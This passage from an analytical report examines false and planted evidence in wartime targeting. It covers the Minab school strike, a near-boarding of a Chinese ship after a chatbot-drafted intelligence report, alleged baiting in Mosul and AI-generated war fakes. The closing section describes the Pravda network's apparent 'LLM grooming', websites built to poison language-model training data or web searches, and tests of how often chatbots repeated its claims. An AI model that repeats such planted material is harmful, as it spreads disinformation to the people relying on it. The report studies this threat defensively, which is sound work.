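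The UN mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, one on the school in Minab and one on a sports centre in Lamerd. Gulf News reported 22 deaths in Lamerd, which would leave at least 156 at the school.

Most of these numbers come from the Iranian authorities. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objects that only regime sources had confirmed any toll, and that the graves in satellite pictures did not match the claimed number. Human Rights Watch found some independent support when it obtained lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to ages and other details on body bags and caskets. There is still no final count, but any plausible correction would still leave this a deadly strike on a school.

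#### What remains in dispute

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry say some personnel knew within hours. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. The UN mission concluded that the Americans had acted recklessly and that the school building was the intended point of impact, so this was not a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The State Department rejected the report.

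Zand also told Fox News that the school served children of the Guard's navy personnel, and she took its location as evidence that Iran uses civilians as shields. Having pupils from navy families would not make the school a base, and the UN mission found no evidence of military use. There is also no evidence that Iran wanted the school bombed. The Americans had themselves classified the building as military long before the war, based on information that was once correct.

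The sources who disagree about AI's role also disagree about who is to blame. Albergotti's sources blame the human analysts who compiled the target lists, while officials in the Pentagon inquiry also fault staff for relying too much on Maven.

A fuller account remains secret. Investigators from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. In October Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

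#### Public sources that showed a school

The strike on the school in Minab is a strong argument against keeping public material out of targeting altogether, even though that would be a simple defence against planted posts. The school had its own website, and Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that archived copies of the site place the school next to the Guard compound. The school also appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings, and its play area was visible on Google Earth. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Banning such searches would not have protected an army from errors in its own database.

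Public information would not necessarily have saved the school. The analyst's 2019 note was correct and came from inside the intelligence services, but the building stayed on the list. A web page could have helped only if it had reached someone with the time to read it and the authority to remove the building.

An army could keep the benefit of public material and limit the danger by treating it as sufficient grounds for pausing a planned strike, but never for nominating a target. Under this rule, a week of false posts could not on their own get the sixty-bed hospital targeted as a command post, while a school website could still prompt a second look at Minab. An enemy could abuse the rule by inventing a school website for a real headquarters. The army would then lose some time on a second look, which is far less harmful than wrongly striking a school.

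The public record of the Minab school would also have been hard to fake, because the website, the business listing and ten years of satellite pictures came from different sources, and most of the material predated the war by years. A new shelter has no such history, so a true post about it and a planted one may be hard to tell apart, and the army would have to decide how many doubtful warnings to check.

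### The Chinese ship

American forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, and most of the available detail comes from outlets that relayed its story. Bresnick and Probasco say the supposed components were bound for Iran, but according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

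The belief began with a chatbot query about the ship's cargo manifest. In Ynet's account, which is the fullest, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

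The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the report. The format made the next mistake easier because officers are used to treating such reports as reliable, and nothing in the layout distinguished this one from a report that an experienced analyst had built from the original documents.

Commanders accepted the conclusion and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered how the analyst had produced it, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued its commercial voyage. One of CNN's sources called the analyst's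 report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

All of this rests on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command responded to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the public has only the sources' word that the report was wrong. The accounts also do not explain why officials decided to look again. Checking the origin of a report may be routine before a boarding, in which case the existing procedure partly worked, or somebody may have asked by chance. The sources lean towards the second explanation. They said that similar errors had happened before and that no common rules exist for verifying AI-generated information before an operation.

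Those who relayed the story describe the error as a hallucination. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, or it may have found a real passage, in a public or secret source, and misread it or attached it to the wrong ship. It is unclear from the reporting which happened. There is no indication that any such passage was planted.

A hallucination and a planted falsehood would have looked the same to the commander, since both arrive as a confidently worded sentence in a familiar format. But the check that caught the hallucination might work less well on planted evidence. Once officials learned that a chatbot had produced the finding, they could go back to the underlying intelligence and see that it did not support the claim. If the evidence had been planted, they would have found a source that did support the claim, and would then have had to ask who wrote it and why, with aircraft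 already in the air.

The chatbot's access to secret intelligence may even have made the false result more persuasive. A reader who knows that a system draws on intercepted communications may assume that the intercepts support its conclusion, even when the decisive detail came from a web page or had no source at all.

### The Retroville shopping centre

Late on 20 March 2022, a Russian missile destroyed much of the Retroville shopping centre in north-western Kyiv. Ukrainian authorities reported at least eight dead. Russia's defence ministry said the next day that the centre was no longer open and that Ukrainian forces were using it to store rockets and reload launchers. The ministry cited drone footage of a rocket launcher firing and then driving to a building beside the mall.

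A public post may also have contributed. Ukraine's security service said it had traced a Kyiv resident who had posted a TikTok video of Ukrainian military vehicles near the centre, and it released a recording of him apologising. In the same week, parliament made it a crime to publish Ukrainian troop positions.

As at Thuqban, a post preceded a strike and its author apologised afterwards, but here the attacker published its own evidence. If the drone footage is what the ministry claimed, Russian forces had watched the launcher themselves and did not need the TikTok video, although it could have told them where to send the drone. Russia has not said that it used the video. The Ukrainian authorities had a reason to stress the video's role, because they were trying to stop people from filming troops.

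The video also seems to have been genuine. Nobody has shown that it was staged, or that the vehicles in it were anything but Ukrainian. Retroville is therefore not an example of false information turning a civilian site into a target, though that doesn't settle whether the strike was lawful given the harm to the people there. The case does show that a government at war believed one resident's clip could help bring a missile down on a building. If an attacker's staff do use such clips, they would need a way to tell genuine ones from fakes, and the drone footage suggests they could do so by looking at the place before firing.

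### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones destroyed three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a charity distributing food in Gaza, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the route with the Israeli military in advance, but the drone operators believed the cars were carrying Hamas gunmen.

The unit relied on its own drone video. According to the military's inquiry, published four days later, the unit saw an armed man on one of the aid trucks as the convoy drove to a warehouse. When the cars left the warehouse, an operator thought someone carrying a rifle had got into one of them. The inquiry concluded that the object was probably a bag. The charity had put its logo on the cars' roofs, but the drone's camera could not pick it up in the dark.

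The army already had the information that should have corrected the operators, but an officer had not read messages explaining that the workers would leave the warehouse in cars rather than the trucks. The unit struck the first car, then the second after survivors had moved into it, and then the third, all within a few minutes. The army dismissed two officers, reprimanded three senior commanders and said the attack had broken the army's own rules.

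World Central Kitchen said the Israeli military could not credibly investigate itself and called for an independent inquiry. Australia, which had lost a citizen, sent a retired air chief marshal, Mark Binskin, to examine the Israeli investigation. He found that the military did not appear to have knowingly attacked the charity. He also found that armed local guards travelling with the convoy had added to the confusion by making it look as if Hamas had taken control of the trucks.

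No public post or planted evidence is known to have played a part. The case still weakens the earlier assumption that a drone following the moving convoy would normally provide better evidence than any report. The operators had live video but misread it after they had seen a gunman and expected to see more. A rumour might lead a drone crew watching the hospital to make a similar mistake. The aid agency's best protection would be notifying the military of its route, but in Gaza this failed because the information did not reach the drone operators.

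## Staging a scene to draw a strike and publicise it

An armed group that cannot shoot down aircraft may still be able to make air strikes politically damaging for its opponent. If one bomb kills a hundred civilians, the side that dropped it may lose allies, tighten its rules for air strikes or pause its bombing, while the group may lose only a house and a few fighters. The group therefore has a motive to provoke such a strike, especially when its opponent claims to protect civilians and answers to voters and the press.

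Civilian deaths have changed the course of fighting before. Michael Rose, the British general who commanded UN troops in Bosnia, told the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that the attack on Sarajevo's Markale market in February 1994 had "created an opportunity for progress towards peace". Other witnesses said the shelling of the city almost stopped for some weeks. In March 2017 more than a hundred people died when an American bomb hit a house in the Iraqi city of Mosul. Gibbons-Neff's *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul* cites Airwars data showing that the US-led coalition sharply reduced its sorties over the city the following month. Neither lull shows that anyone arranged the deaths, but an armed group could conclude from these lulls that civilian deaths will bring it a respite from attack.

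### Provoking, shielding, exploiting and faking

Suppose pictures of dead patients at the sixty-bed hospital are spreading online. The defenders may have provoked a strike by firing from the roof, wanting the enemy to hit a building full of patients. They may instead have been shielding a position by putting fighters in the hospital, hoping the patients would deter an attack. They may have had no part in the strike and exploited it afterwards by publicising what the attacker did by mistake or on purpose. Or somebody may have faked the strike with generated images or pictures from another war.

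Provoking a strike is easy to confuse with using human shields because both put fighters and civilians in the same building. Shielding works only if the enemy knows the civilians are there, so defenders have reason to make them visible, while a group that wants the strike has reason to hide them. Colonel Joe Scrocca, a coalition spokesman in Iraq, drew this distinction in a news story from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. He said that ISIS, which then held much of Mosul, was "smuggling civilians into buildings so we won't see them".

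Truth Hounds (2022), a Ukrainian human rights group, accuses Russian soldiers and their Donetsk allies of using civilians in Mariupol's intensive care hospital as human shields, which is a war crime. If the accusation is true, the soldiers were counting on the Ukrainians not to fire.

The strike on the school in Minab is an example of exploitation, because Iranian state media publicised it but Iran is not known to have done anything to draw it. Almost any government would publicise the killing of its schoolchildren, so publicity after a strike is weak evidence that the government provoked it.

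To prove a provocation, an investigator would have to show that the fighters intended to draw fire and knew that civilians were present. Signs of planned publicity, such as a camera crew waiting nearby, would strengthen the case. But each of these facts could have another explanation on its own. Fighters shoot from houses because the battle is there, they often know that families are inside, and many armed groups routinely film their operations. An order, an intercepted conversation or a captured fighter's testimony would be much better evidence of intent than physical evidence from the site.

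### The strike in al-Jadida

The Mosul strike is the best-documented case in which a military has accused its enemy of provoking a strike. On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service began advancing into a new part of the al-Jadida district. Two snipers on the second storey of a house fired on its soldiers, and Iraqi commanders asked for an air strike. A coalition cell in Erbil approved a single 500-pound bomb, which hit the house at 8:24.

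*Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) reports the findings of the American investigation led by Brigadier General Matthew Isler of the US Air Force. According to his engineers, the bomb should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building, but the whole house collapsed. Isler found that the two snipers and 101 civilians died inside, and that four more civilians died next door. He could not establish what happened to another 36 people mentioned by witnesses and news media.

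Isler attributed the collapse to explosives that ISIS had placed at the back of the second storey, with more than four times the explosive weight of the bomb. Investigators found traces of PETN and nitroglycerin, which were not consistent with the bomb's filling. They also found a crater at the rear of the house, although the bomb had come in at the front. Nobody had seen the explosives being brought in, but Isler told reporters that there had been "multiple opportunities for that to happen", according to Task & Purpose's *DoD Investigation Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike Says US Bomb Ignited ISIS Explosives*.

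Nobody on the coalition side had seen the civilians either. *Pentagon Reveals Results Of Probe Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike* (Welna, 2017) reported that bad weather had kept surveillance aircraft from watching the house for two days and that Iraqi observers could not see parts of its front. The timing may explain this as much as the weather does. A man who had sheltered in the house told Human Rights Watch that ISIS ordered families out of nearby streets on 9 March, and that about 140 people had reached the house by 15 March (*Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns*, 2017). The Iraqi troops had held their line for only three days before the strike, so many of the civilians may have been indoors before the observers arrived.

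#### Whether ISIS wanted the strike

Isler's written summary states that ISIS knew about the civilians and deliberately placed the explosives, but not that ISIS wanted the coalition to bomb the house. Isler went further in his briefing, saying that ISIS had intentionally lured the strike, knowing that civilians were inside and that the explosives would probably bring the building down. Welna reported this claim as the inquiry's conclusion. The Pentagon kept the full report secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Isler had evidence of intent that he left out of the summary.

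Some of the published evidence suggests otherwise. Isler himself found that the civilians had come voluntarily, at the invitation of a well-known neighbour. The man next door testified that ISIS fighters had advised him to take his family north by the morning of 17 March, and had said ISIS would not be to blame for whatever happened if they stayed.

The owner of a smaller house nearby told Human Rights Watch that an ISIS fighter had come at about nine the evening before and told him and the owner of the large house that everyone should leave and go deeper into ISIS territory. The families were getting ready to go when the explosion came. This account is harder to reconcile with baiting, because a group that needed civilians to die in the large house would be unlikely to tell them to leave.

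The snipers and explosives could also have been part of an ordinary defence of the district. ISIS was expecting an attack, and Isler's summary describes its fighters planting bombs, preparing car bombs and knocking holes through walls to move between houses unseen. Explosives in a house on the front line could have been meant for Iraqi soldiers. This strike was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements that the coalition carried out that day in support of the Iraqi advance. With so many strikes in a district where families were hiding from the fighting, one could easily hit a crowded house that nobody had set up as bait.

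Reports from elsewhere in Mosul make the accusation more plausible. According to The World's *ISIS has found a new, deadly use for human shields in Mosul* (2017), Osgood, a journalist with informants in the city, had heard several times before 17 March that ISIS was confining people in buildings and shooting at aircraft to provoke an attack. US officials cited at least three recent attempts to bait the coalition, and in April they released a video as evidence. Military Times' *The Pentagon says this video shows ISIS using sinister new tactics* (2017) notes that the Pentagon was on the defensive at the time over several investigations into civilian deaths.

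The public evidence that ISIS knew about the civilians is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it wanted them bombed. Isler's summary also contains nothing about prepared publicity. Photographs of the rubble spread widely on social media, but grieving residents and rescue workers had their own reasons to share them.

#### What residents and Iraqi officials disputed

Residents rejected the central findings. "There were no explosives in the house, only families," Ahmad Abdul Karim, who had sheltered across the street, said in Gulf News' *Iraqis demand compensation after US probe into Mosul strike*. He and other neighbours also denied that fighters had been in the building. But a survivor had told Human Rights Watch that he saw one ISIS fighter passing through at about 8:15, a few minutes before the bomb hit. The neighbours may have been right about what they saw without knowing what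 was on the upper floor.

On 26 March the Iraqi army contradicted the Americans, denying that the coalition was responsible and blaming ISIS bombs for the deaths. A commander in the Counter Terrorism Service said the damage looked like an internal explosion rather than an air strike. But his service had called in the strike, and on the same day its personnel stopped Human Rights Watch from visiting the site.

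Estimates of the dead differ widely. Airwars' *CIVCAS Cell Initial Assessment* (2022), a US military form, records the highest, the monitoring group's range of 230 to 520. Rescue teams recovered more than 200 bodies from the area, but fighting had destroyed other houses there around the same time. Iraq's civil defence first reported 278 dead and lowered the figure to 142 after the Americans published their findings.

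That revised figure is almost exactly the sum of Isler's 105 confirmed deaths and his 36 unresolved cases. In March, the man who had sheltered in the house had independently told Human Rights Watch that he and the rescue workers had pulled out at least 100 bodies and that relatives were looking for another 37 people. A toll of about 140 for this one strike therefore seems more likely than 105, and the higher counts probably include deaths in other buildings.

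### An attempt that failed

A few weeks later, ISIS fighters in Mosul fired from the windows of a house to draw attention to it and planned to slip next door through a hole in the wall, according to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat. "They were trying to bait us into destroying this building," said Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, an American officer who was working with the Iraqi forces. Nobody called in a strike, according to Oman Observer's *Civilians complicate final phase of Mosul fight*.

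The fighters' behaviour in this case fits a provocation better than anything the Americans published about al-Jadida, because fighters who show themselves and then leave seem to want the enemy to hit an empty position. But snipers also move after firing to stay alive, and only Browning's interpretation is public. His restraint also prevented the strike that would have brought investigators to the house.

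### When the attacker alleges provocation or military use

An army that has killed civilians has a strong motive to say that the enemy arranged it. It may also hold the drone video and intercepted calls that could show whether this is true, and can choose which to publish.

Even a claim that sounds cautious can be wrong. Eleven days after the al-Jadida strike, the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, accepted there was "at least a fair chance" that the coalition had caused the deaths. In the statement the Department of Defense (2017) published, he also cited reports that ISIS might have trapped the civilians and rigged the house. Asked whether the enemy had gathered them there, he said "it sure looks like they were", according to Gibbons-Neff. His own side's investigation later found that a neighbour had invited them.

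Townsend had some reason for his suspicion, because Iraqi troops had reported finding two other houses in the city rigged with explosives, one holding 45 hostages and the other 25. But those finds did not show how people came to be in this house, or that ISIS was trying to draw air strikes. It could have detonated the explosives itself or intended them for troops who came to rescue the hostages.

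#### The maternity hospital in Mariupol

On 9 March 2022 an attack severely damaged the maternity and children's hospital in Mariupol, a Ukrainian port that Russian forces were besieging. Experts who investigated for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) reported that three people died and about 17 were injured, and that a wounded pregnant woman and her baby died later.

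Russian officials first called the attack on the Mariupol maternity hospital fake news and accused Ukraine of staging it. On 10 March 2022 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov instead said that the Azov Battalion, a Ukrainian unit, had turned the hospital into a base, and that there had been no women, children or staff in it "for a long time" (Interfax, *Mariupol maternity hospital was radical Azov battalion's base*). The same day the Kremlin's spokesman said that he had no clear information and would ask the military (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Defers to Russian Military on Deadly Mariupol Hospital Attack*, 2022). On 11 March Russia's ambassador to the United Nations showed a photograph of a crater and attributed it to a mine planted in the ground.

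These accounts contradict each other. One says Ukraine staged the explosion with a mine, while the other justifies it as a Russian attack on an Azov base.

The OSCE experts checked the pictures offered as proof that the hospital was in military use. One showed a tank and armed people in front of a building said to be the hospital, and a video showed what appeared to be a soldier with an anti-tank missile on a roof. Satellite images showed no structure matching either building within a kilometre of the hospital. Pictures from just before and after the attack showed a working hospital, and UN human rights monitors had verified that it was operating. VOA's *Russia's Top Diplomat Gaslights Victims of Mariupol Maternity Ward Attack* rated Lavrov's claim false and published a photograph of an injured pregnant woman walking down the stairs of the damaged building.

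The mismatched pictures do not rule out that fighters entered the hospital at some point. The evidence that patients and staff were in the building damages Lavrov's account more, because he had said there were none. The OSCE experts concluded that Russia carried out the attack and, judging by Russia's own explanations, did so deliberately. They also found that Russia gave no effective warning and that those responsible committed a war crime.

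Russia said it had warned the UN Security Council on 7 March, two days before the attack, that the hospital was being used for military purposes. A false claim like this is planted evidence if it enters the public record before a strike. The OSCE experts lacked information about how Russia planned its attacks, so it is unclear whether the claim influenced the officers who chose the target or only served to justify their choice.

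#### The Koševo hospital in Sarajevo

Both kinds of accusation can be partly true of the same hospital. During the siege of Sarajevo, Bosnian Serb forces repeatedly shelled Koševo hospital, in the part of the city that the Bosnian army held. The ICTY's trial judges found in 2003 that Bosnian mortar crews had fired from the hospital grounds or close by, and that this "may have provoked" return fire. A Norwegian photojournalist who lived nearby had heard or seen such mortars on perhaps a dozen nights. After firing a few rounds, the crews took the mortars apart and drove them away.

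The judges could not establish which casualties resulted from these exchanges. They also found that Serb forces had at times fired directly at the hospital buildings with no possible military target, once hitting the third floor with artillery and anti-aircraft fire. A UN liaison officer testified that, according to UN sources, the shelling of the hospital had begun before the Bosnian army first fired mortars from it. One ICTY judge, who dissented from much of the judgment, listed the hospital among the protected sites from which the Bosnian army had attacked.

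In this finding, "provoked" describes a cause. The judges did not find that the mortar crews wanted the enemy to hit the hospital. The crews may have chosen the spot for cover, which would be closer to shielding. Their presence did not explain the attacks that had no military target. An investigator therefore has to examine each strike separately, even when one side has proved that the other used the site.

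An army's unsupported claim that a site was in military use is almost no evidence that it was, because the army would probably make the claim either way. Evidence that others can check is more useful. For example, the drone footage from the Retroville shopping centre showed a launcher driving to an identifiable building, while the pictures from Mariupol showed a different place.

### What AI changes

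None of these cases shows an AI system being baited. In al-Jadida, soldiers on the ground saw the snipers and asked for the strike, months before Maven's algorithms reached Somalia. The siege of Sarajevo took place two decades earlier, and the findings on Mariupol do not mention targeting software.

AI could nevertheless make parts of a provocation easier. The fighters in Mosul had to expose themselves to attract attention, and two of them died in al-Jadida. If an army relies on public posts to find targets, false reports might attract some of that attention from a safe distance, and language models make such reports easy to write. The models also make it easier to translate and caption footage of the dead for foreign audiences within minutes of a strike.

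Even with AI, the hardest part would remain, because civilians would have to be in the building, the attacker would have to overlook them, and everyone involved would have to keep the plan secret. A group that wants only the pictures could instead generate images of a strike that never happened, so AI may encourage faked strikes more than provoked ones. A real strike holds up better under investigation, though, because satellites can photograph the ruin and others can confirm the victims' names.

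Software may also be worse than people at detecting a provocation. Browning became suspicious because the fighters seemed to want him to see them. A system that scores buildings for signs of military activity would probably give the house a higher score because of the same gunfire, unless its designers had designed it to account for the possibility that the enemy was exposing itself on purpose.

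## Fabricated material observed in recent wars

When software collects public posts about a war, a search for one air base may return a resident's video, an official statement, hundreds of reposts and a fact-checker's article that reproduces a fake to debunk it. Journalists and researchers have examined many recent fakes, but they can rarely tell whether a military system also collected them.

### The Tehran Times image

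In early March 2026 the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, in which the vehicles stand in the same places. But that picture shows a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain.

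The "after" image was an AI-altered version of the same picture. Buildings had changed shape, architectural lines were inconsistent and the debris formed repetitive patterns that a real blast would not leave. Chopra (2026), in the AFP report *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, also notes a simpler clue, that a row of cars stood in identical positions in both pictures, which were supposedly taken a year apart.

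Watermarks exposed other fakes from the same weeks. DW found the visible mark of Google's Gemini model on a picture of burning oil fields in Qatar. AFP detected SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in an image that seemed to show American and Israeli jets bombing the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran kept the real planes elsewhere. That image also contained gibberish coordinates. A watermark exposes a fake only if the forger uses a tool that adds one and fails to remove it.

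The Tehran Times image was harder to dismiss because Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images from Airbus and the American company Planet Labs showed damage there. Someone who recognised the base and looked for other reports would have learned of the attack, and might have taken this as confirmation of the picture. A forged picture of the sixty-bed hospital would be hard to dismiss for a similar reason, because the building and the roads around it would match maps of the area.

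DW counted more than 950,000 views of the newspaper's post, and AFP reported millions of views as the image spread in several languages. These figures are not evidence that any military analyst believed it. If one did, Iran itself was the most likely victim, because its planners might have removed an intact radar in Qatar from their target list.

### Counts of AI fakes in the war with Iran

*Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026) reports that The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the war with Iran. They reached millions of people on X, TikTok, Facebook and other platforms, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. One viral video showed missiles hitting the Tel Aviv skyline. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed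 to have attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, pictures of the ship in flames spread widely, although the United States said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged.

The figure of 110 counts only what reporters found, so it is a poor guide to the share of war posts that were fake. It leaves out old footage with new captions and any fakes good enough to escape notice. On 4 March Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, said that the war "might have already broken the record" for viral AI-generated material. EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, which quotes him, also describes users dismissing genuine images as false. This matters for a new shelter because an analyst may distrust a genuine photograph that could be the shelter's best protection.

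Cyabra, the analytics company that General O'Brien advises, found that most of the fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda. Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University, told The New York Times that the fakes were meant to exaggerate Iran's military strength and the losses of America's allies. Some of the people who made them may have just wanted money. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out that X pays users according to how often others see their posts, which rewards anyone who invents a spectacular attack. An analyst therefore cannot conclude that Iran made a picture just because it flatters Iran.

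### Imposter analysts and picture agencies

Chopra reports that imposter OSINT accounts are imitating the digital investigators who expose forgeries, and seem to be undermining their work. Tal Hagin, an information-warfare analyst, told AFP that public satellite images had offered a way around censorship in countries such as Iran, and that "disinformation agents" now exploit the trust this created.

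The best-documented imposter account posed as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite imagery and publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. The account appeared on X in January 2026, gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland" and added MizarVision's logo to its pictures. One picture showed smoke rising from the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. The oil tanks matched the real site, but every plume was at nearly the same stage because somebody had copied one explosion several times. MizarVision disowned all such accounts in February, and this one has since gone offline.

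The real MizarVision had published detailed images of American military activity during the war, so people following the conflict had reason to take its name seriously. The imposter used that name to deceive them, whereas the post about the quarry at Thuqban apparently came from a sincere amateur who made a mistake. Anyone who checked the two accounts would have found that she had a real record of analysis and that the imposter's account was only weeks old.

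False pictures can also gain credibility when reputable agencies and news outlets distribute them. The German magazine Der Spiegel removed several images from its coverage of Iran because they were very likely AI-generated. According to The Decoder, they came from an agency called SalamPix and entered German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR were also among the outlets affected. An Iranian photographer admitted putting images from a Revolutionary Guards platform into this supply chain without labelling them.

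By then, an analyst reading the German press might have found the same material in several newspapers that had independent newsrooms but had all bought from the same chain. Professional editors had also missed the problem, even though they at least could ask an agency where the pictures came from. A system that summarises the articles may keep only the newspapers' names.

### The satellite imagery blackout

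Fact-checkers exposed the Tehran Times image with an archive picture, but an archive picture can't show whether launchers are in a hospital yard this week. That takes a current image. Chopra gives an example from Niger. After militants attacked the airport in the capital, Niamey, pictures spread of its civilian terminal on fire. The American satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to confirm that the pictures were fake.

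Journalists covering the war with Iran got much of their recent imagery from Planet Labs, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. The company restricted access in three steps, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). On 6 March it delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. On 4 April it began withholding the region's images indefinitely, including those taken since 8 March, but promised to release some case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

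Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using the images to target allied forces and civilians. In March it called the delay its own decision, and Vantor, which was also limiting access, said no government had ordered it to do so (The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). By April Planet was telling customers that the US government had asked all providers to withhold images voluntarily. Vantor said it had received no explicit request.

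Researchers found the case for a short delay more convincing than the case for an indefinite one. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that two weeks would be enough to stop an enemy from using the images for targeting. He suspected that the longer restriction had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the decision seemed to affect the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield.

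CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, although Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that members of Congress and the administration suspected they had. Iran has its own satellite data, and several news outlets reported that it also received imagery from China and targeting data from Russia. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped showing.

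#### What investigators lost

The first pictures of the school in Minab came out before satellite companies began restricting journalists' access to images. Investigators used them, together with video of the missile, to show that the United States had probably carried out the strike. Defense Secretary Hegseth objected that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen", according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

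Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the parties still dispute what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said his team could still use older images to work out where a video was filmed or to map the terrain, but would have to word its findings more carefully until a recent image became available.

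The Washington Post examined satellite images that Iran had released as proof of more than a hundred successful strikes. It compared them with the latest high-resolution Planet images it could get and with coarser ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. The Iranian pictures appeared genuine. The Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. An analyst who ignored everything the enemy published would have discarded accurate evidence, but distinguishing these pictures from the Tehran Times fake required other images for comparison.

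Bellingcat found that, beginning on 28 March, Copernicus images of Gaza, Israel, part of the West Bank and several stretches of sea arrived with an additional delay of about 24 hours. Libnanews' *Satellitenbilder* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 5 November that it restricts some images to protect European interests, but did not name the areas.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery, but in late November Militarnyi still described access as only partly restored. The US military kept its own satellites throughout, so the blackout did not prevent it from checking a false claim about a hospital. Aid agencies and journalists, who might have warned the military that the claim was false, had less imagery to use as evidence.

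### Misinformation among OSINT accounts

People who follow a war closely also spread false claims without a forger's help. Palmieri and colleagues cite an estimate, covering 1.96 million tweets and 48 communities, that about 9 per cent of the content in professional OSINT communities was misinformation. The figure probably comes from *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (2025), a study of tweets about the Russia-Ukraine war.

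The study maps Twitter accounts as a network in which mentions and retweets connect accounts, and frequent contact strengthens the connection. Software groups the accounts that interact closely, and the researchers compare the groups' topics, political sympathies and levels of misinformation. For the 9 per cent estimate, they also used GraphSAGE, a neural network that describes each account partly through the accounts connected to it. Some groups spread more misinformation than others, although one of the study's two analyses separated them less clearly.

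Nearly two million tweets are too many to check by hand, so the estimate depends on how accurately software identifies false ones. If the software caught 80 per cent of false tweets and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound ones, it would flag 9 per cent of all tweets when only about 5 per cent were false. The estimate also doesn't separate deliberate lies from honest mistakes, because both count as misinformation.

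Even at a rate of 9 per cent, an analyst who picked ten tweets at random would have a 61 per cent chance of including at least one false one. In practice the chance depends on which accounts the analyst follows, because misinformation is concentrated in some communities.

### Websites that may be meant for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers but publish millions of articles a year. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles might be written for the software that gathers text for language models, a practice it called LLM grooming. Such articles could poison a model's training data or serve as planted evidence when a chatbot searches the web.

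Tests of how well this works have had conflicting results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Some of the questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or were worded as if by someone trying to produce propaganda.

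Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). The four chatbots they tested repeated Russian disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 per cent, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or the claim disputed. The researchers attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and doubt that anyone successfully manipulated the models.

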